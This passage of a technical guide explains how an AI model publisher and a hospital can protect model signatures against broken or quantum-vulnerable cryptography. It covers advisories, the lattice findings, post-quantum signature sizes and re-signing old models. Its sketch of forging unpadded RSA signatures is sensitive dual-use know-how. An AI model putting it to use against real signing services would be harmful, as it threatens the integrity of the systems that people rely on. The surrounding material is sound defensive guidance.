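A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a particular answer came from particular weights, without requiring trust in the chip maker. The company would first commit to the weights of version 3, for example by publishing their cryptographic digest. With each answer, it would supply a proof that running those weights on the hospital's prompt produces that answer. Extracting a key from a TEE wouldn't help the company forge such a proof.

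Producing a proof for each answer takes a lot of computation because the proof must cover an enormous number of calculations. In 2025, Cai and colleagues described this overhead as substantial for large language models and considered trusted execution environments (TEEs) more practical. A hospital could still request proofs for a few randomly chosen letters, provided the company had to commit to each letter before learning which ones the hospital would check.

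## Signature algorithms under attack and the move to post-quantum signatures

All the checks between the publisher and the running model depend on nobody being able to make a valid signature without the private key. Three algorithms produce most of these signatures. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into its two primes. ECDSA and Ed25519 rely on the difficulty of finding the private number a from the public key a·B, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Anyone who could solve the relevant problem quickly could compute a private key from the public one.

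A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended elliptic curves over RSA in 2005. Ten years later, the NSA advised organisations that hadn't switched to wait for algorithms that resist quantum computers. NIST released the first of these post-quantum standards in 2024.

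Most guidance sets the minimum strength at 128 bits, meaning the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ operations. NIST estimates that RSA with a 3072-bit key and ECDSA on the P-256 curve both meet this minimum (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*).

These estimates hold only until somebody finds a better attack. Sigstore's maintainers could patch the Ed25519 flaw of December 2026 because it was a programming mistake. A weakness in the mathematics would affect even correctly written programs, and the only remedy would be to replace the keys, certificates and signatures.

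### Why forgery is worse for models than for TLS

Suppose that in 2029 somebody finds a practical way to compute private keys for the algorithm the publisher used to sign version 3. The same method might let an attacker impersonate the hospital's endpoint, but only in new connections and only until clients stop accepting the algorithm.

The signature on version 3 stays in use much longer, because servers may check it at every restart for years. The attacker could read the publisher's public key from the signature file, compute the private key, and sign a doctored model. This would work even though the publisher had destroyed its copy of the private key in 2027. If the timestamp authority used the same algorithm, the attacker could also forge a timestamp dated 2026. The ten-minute limit on Sigstore certificates would fail in the same way if the attacker could also compute the log's private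 key.

### The RSA results of 2026

The public results on RSA mainly concern obsolete 1024-bit keys. Factoring a 1024-bit key takes an estimated 2⁸⁰ operations, while a 3072-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸, some 280 trillion times as many. Public code-signing certificates have required RSA keys of at least 3072 bits since 2021.

TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes how a team including Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego forged a signature for a 1024-bit RSA key without factoring it. The forgery took about 2⁶⁵ operations, or 1,380 core-years, spread over several months on a university cluster. Factoring the key would have taken an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years. Heninger said that cryptographers had estimated that breaking one such key would cost tens of millions of dollars, probably within reach of large technology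 companies or the NSA.

The attack requires a service that signs unpadded numbers. An unpadded RSA signature on a number x is xᵈ mod N, where d is the private key. Because 2ᵈ × 3ᵈ = 6ᵈ, anyone who has the signatures on 2 and 3 can multiply them to get the signature on 6. The attacker requests a very large number of signatures and uses a variant of a factoring algorithm to combine them into the one they want.

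Some blind-signature systems, in which the signer doesn't see what it signs, provide this kind of access. Ordinary signing software first pads the digest into a number with a fixed format, so an attacker can't obtain signatures on numbers of their choice. The attack therefore doesn't appear to threaten normal model signatures or certificates. A publisher with an RSA key in a hardware module should still check whether the module allows unpadded operations, since an intruder might be able to use them to get signatures on chosen numbers.

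The researchers estimated that, where unpadded access exists, 2048-bit keys have a strength of about 90 bits and 4096-bit keys 119, both below the recommended 128. They had used neither GPUs nor AI tools and expected both to make the attack easier. By November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had made 1024-bit signatures easier to forge and found a more efficient way to factor 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

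### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) urged operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that these advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster transition.

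Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December, saying that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They have also brought forward their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

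On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST seems to mean Anthropic's published papers on lattices, not the private findings. The only public assurance that the private findings leave the new standards intact therefore comes from the two companies that made those findings.

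None of these statements identifies the affected algorithms, and outside experts disagree about what the NSA's guidance implies. The NSA tells operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including EdDSA, and ECDSA on any curve other than P-384 or P-521. RSA is not among its examples. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the NSA could have published the same list without any new attack.

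Garrett finds it odd that the NSA tolerates RSA-2048 in some old systems but not P-256, which is nominally stronger. There may be an innocent reason, since some old software may support nothing better than RSA-2048, while the NSA may know of none that supports P-256 but not P-384. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

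The publisher and the hospital can act without knowing who is right. Valsorda and Hurst both recommend moving to ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature algorithm. Where that isn't possible yet, Valsorda suggests RSA-3072 or P-384. For TLS, both put hybrid key exchange first, because an eavesdropper who records clinical notes today could decrypt them later.

The official deadlines are years away but may change. NIST's October report on the transition disallows quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the most important US government systems must switch to post-quantum signatures by 2031. Soghoian adds that NIST has promised a faster timetable soon.

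### The lattice papers

Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November, and the two companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to those papers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. ML-DSA is secure only if certain problems on module lattices are hard to solve. Module lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes ML-DSA more efficient, and Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

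CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the result matters in theory but not yet in practice. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, consists of outside cryptographers, several of whom had seen the papers two weeks before publication. A module lattice is made of a number of blocks, each of size n. For a fixed number of blocks, the cost of the attack grows roughly as

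n^(c·log₂ n) = 2^(c·(log₂ n)²)

where c depends on the number of blocks. If n doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent rises from 64c to 81c, or by 27%. If the exponent were proportional to n, it would double. Larger blocks therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

However, ML-DSA always uses n = 256 and gains strength by adding blocks. The formula also doesn't specify the size of c. CIRG found that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-DSA, which means that c is well above 15 in this simplified formula. The best earlier attacks need far less computation, and even they are far from practical.

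CIRG expects others to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether this will ever make ML-DSA itself easier to break. It recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break today's algorithms with far fewer resources. It also advises organisations to choose the highest security level their application can support, combine algorithms that rest on different mathematics, and design systems that can quickly replace any one algorithm.

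### The size of post-quantum signatures

NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature algorithm built entirely from hash functions. Model signatures already depend on a hash function for their file digests, so SLH-DSA adds little new mathematics that could fail. Its drawbacks are slow signing and large signatures. The last column of this table gives the total for the signatures and public keys in a typical TLS handshake, if every one used the same algorithm:

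| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | TLS handshake (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 14,724 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 20,449 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 28,319 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 39,344 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 149,088 |

A 140 GB model is nearly 5 million times the size of even the largest of these signatures, so a publisher can follow CIRG's advice and sign each model with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The hospital's software must then require both signatures to be valid. If it accepted either one alone, an attacker would only have to break the weaker algorithm.

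The extra bytes matter more in TLS. A handshake normally contains two public keys and five signatures: one on the server's certificate, one on the intermediate CA's, two from transparency logs, and one that proves the server holds its private key. A server can usually send about 14,600 bytes before it has to wait for the client to acknowledge them. With ML-DSA-44, the keys and signatures alone exceed that limit, so the handshake needs another round trip. If a round trip to a clinic takes 40 milliseconds, every new connection starts 40 milliseconds later.

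#### Merkle tree certificates

Merkle tree certificates avoid most of this overhead. The CA puts its certificates into a hash tree like Rekor's and signs the root instead of each certificate. Browsers receive recent roots in advance. During the handshake, the server sends its public key, a proof that its certificate is in the tree, and one signature to show that it holds the private key.

For a tree of 4 million certificates, the proof has 22 digests, or 704 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, the total is 704 + 1,312 + 2,420 = 4,436 bytes, less than a third of the figure in the table. The tree also serves as a public log, so the server doesn't need to send separate transparency timestamps.

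Google is working with CAs to make these certificates available very early in 2027, and the makers of most other major browsers have announced support. Programs that don't receive the roots in advance, such as a clinic's Python script, will need a longer certificate that includes the CA's signature.

### What the tools support

Post-quantum signatures are much less widely available than post-quantum key exchange. When a publisher signs with its own key, version 1.1 of the OMS Python package accepts only elliptic-curve keys on P-256, P-384 or P-521. A publisher can move to P-384 now and also sign the OMS signature file with ML-DSA, using version 3.5 or later of the OpenSSL cryptographic library. The standard OMS verifier won't check this second signature, so the hospital has to add that check itself.

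Sigstore's public service does not appear to issue certificates for ML-DSA keys yet. A full move to post-quantum signatures would also require new keys for Fulcio, the logs and any timestamp authority, because a Sigstore signature depends on those keys as well as the publisher's.

Publishers that need a certificate from a public CA will probably have to use RSA-3072 or P-384 for now. Private CAs can move to post-quantum signatures sooner, since the organisation controls both the certificates and the software that checks them. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA for private CAs. It makes handshakes larger, but this matters little inside the hospital, where round trips are short and programs keep connections open.

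Hardware is the hardest part to change because many older devices can't be upgraded, although Amazon and Google have offered ML-DSA in their cloud key services since 2025. Garrett notes that most TPMs (security chips built into computers) more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Replacing a key in such a chip with one that uses a stronger algorithm but is stored on an ordinary disk could make the key easier to steal. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so the old chip would still be safer if breaking its algorithm cost more than that. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether breaking it costs that much.

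The NSA warns that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. The keys that sign attestation reports have the same problem, so a server bought for confidential inference in 2027 could still depend on an old algorithm years later. Hurst advises buyers to ask how they can change the algorithm a device uses to verify its firmware. Buyers who ask before purchase can still choose another product if the only way is to replace the circuit board.

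### Signing old models again

An old model needs new evidence while its old signature is still reliable. For version 3, the work has five steps:

1. The hospital lists the algorithms behind the publisher's signature, its certificates and timestamp, and the hospital's own approval.
2. The publisher verifies the old signature and signs the same manifest with a post-quantum key.
3. The hospital obtains the new public key and confirms it in a way that doesn't depend on the old algorithm, such as by telephone.
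4. The hospital checks version 3 against both signatures and signs a new approval with its own post-quantum key.
5. Once every model in use has new signatures, staff set the servers to require them and remove the old keys and roots.

In step 2, the publisher can sign the existing manifest without hashing the weights again, although the standard OMS signing command does rehash them. The digests stay the same because SHA-256 does not need replacing. One version of SLH-DSA is built from SHA-256, so the companies' statement that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected suggests that SHA-256 is also unaffected. The hospital should hash the files in step 4. At 20 minutes for each 140 GB model, 30 models would take about ten hours.

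Step 5 is essential because adding a new root doesn't make the old one safe. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every client that still trusts that root is exposed, even if the client also trusts the replacement.

If the publisher has closed or won't sign again, the hospital can skip steps 2 and 3 and rely on its own approval. Alternatively, an authority that uses a post-quantum key can timestamp the entire signature file. A timestamp issued in time would prove that the old signature existed before anyone could forge it.

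After the old algorithm fails, its signatures no longer prove that a file is genuine. The hospital would have to find the digest of version 3 in a record that an attacker couldn't have changed, such as an offline copy of the approval. A Rekor entry would also work if somebody had saved a root of the log from before the failure, because the proof linking the entry to that root depends only on hashing.
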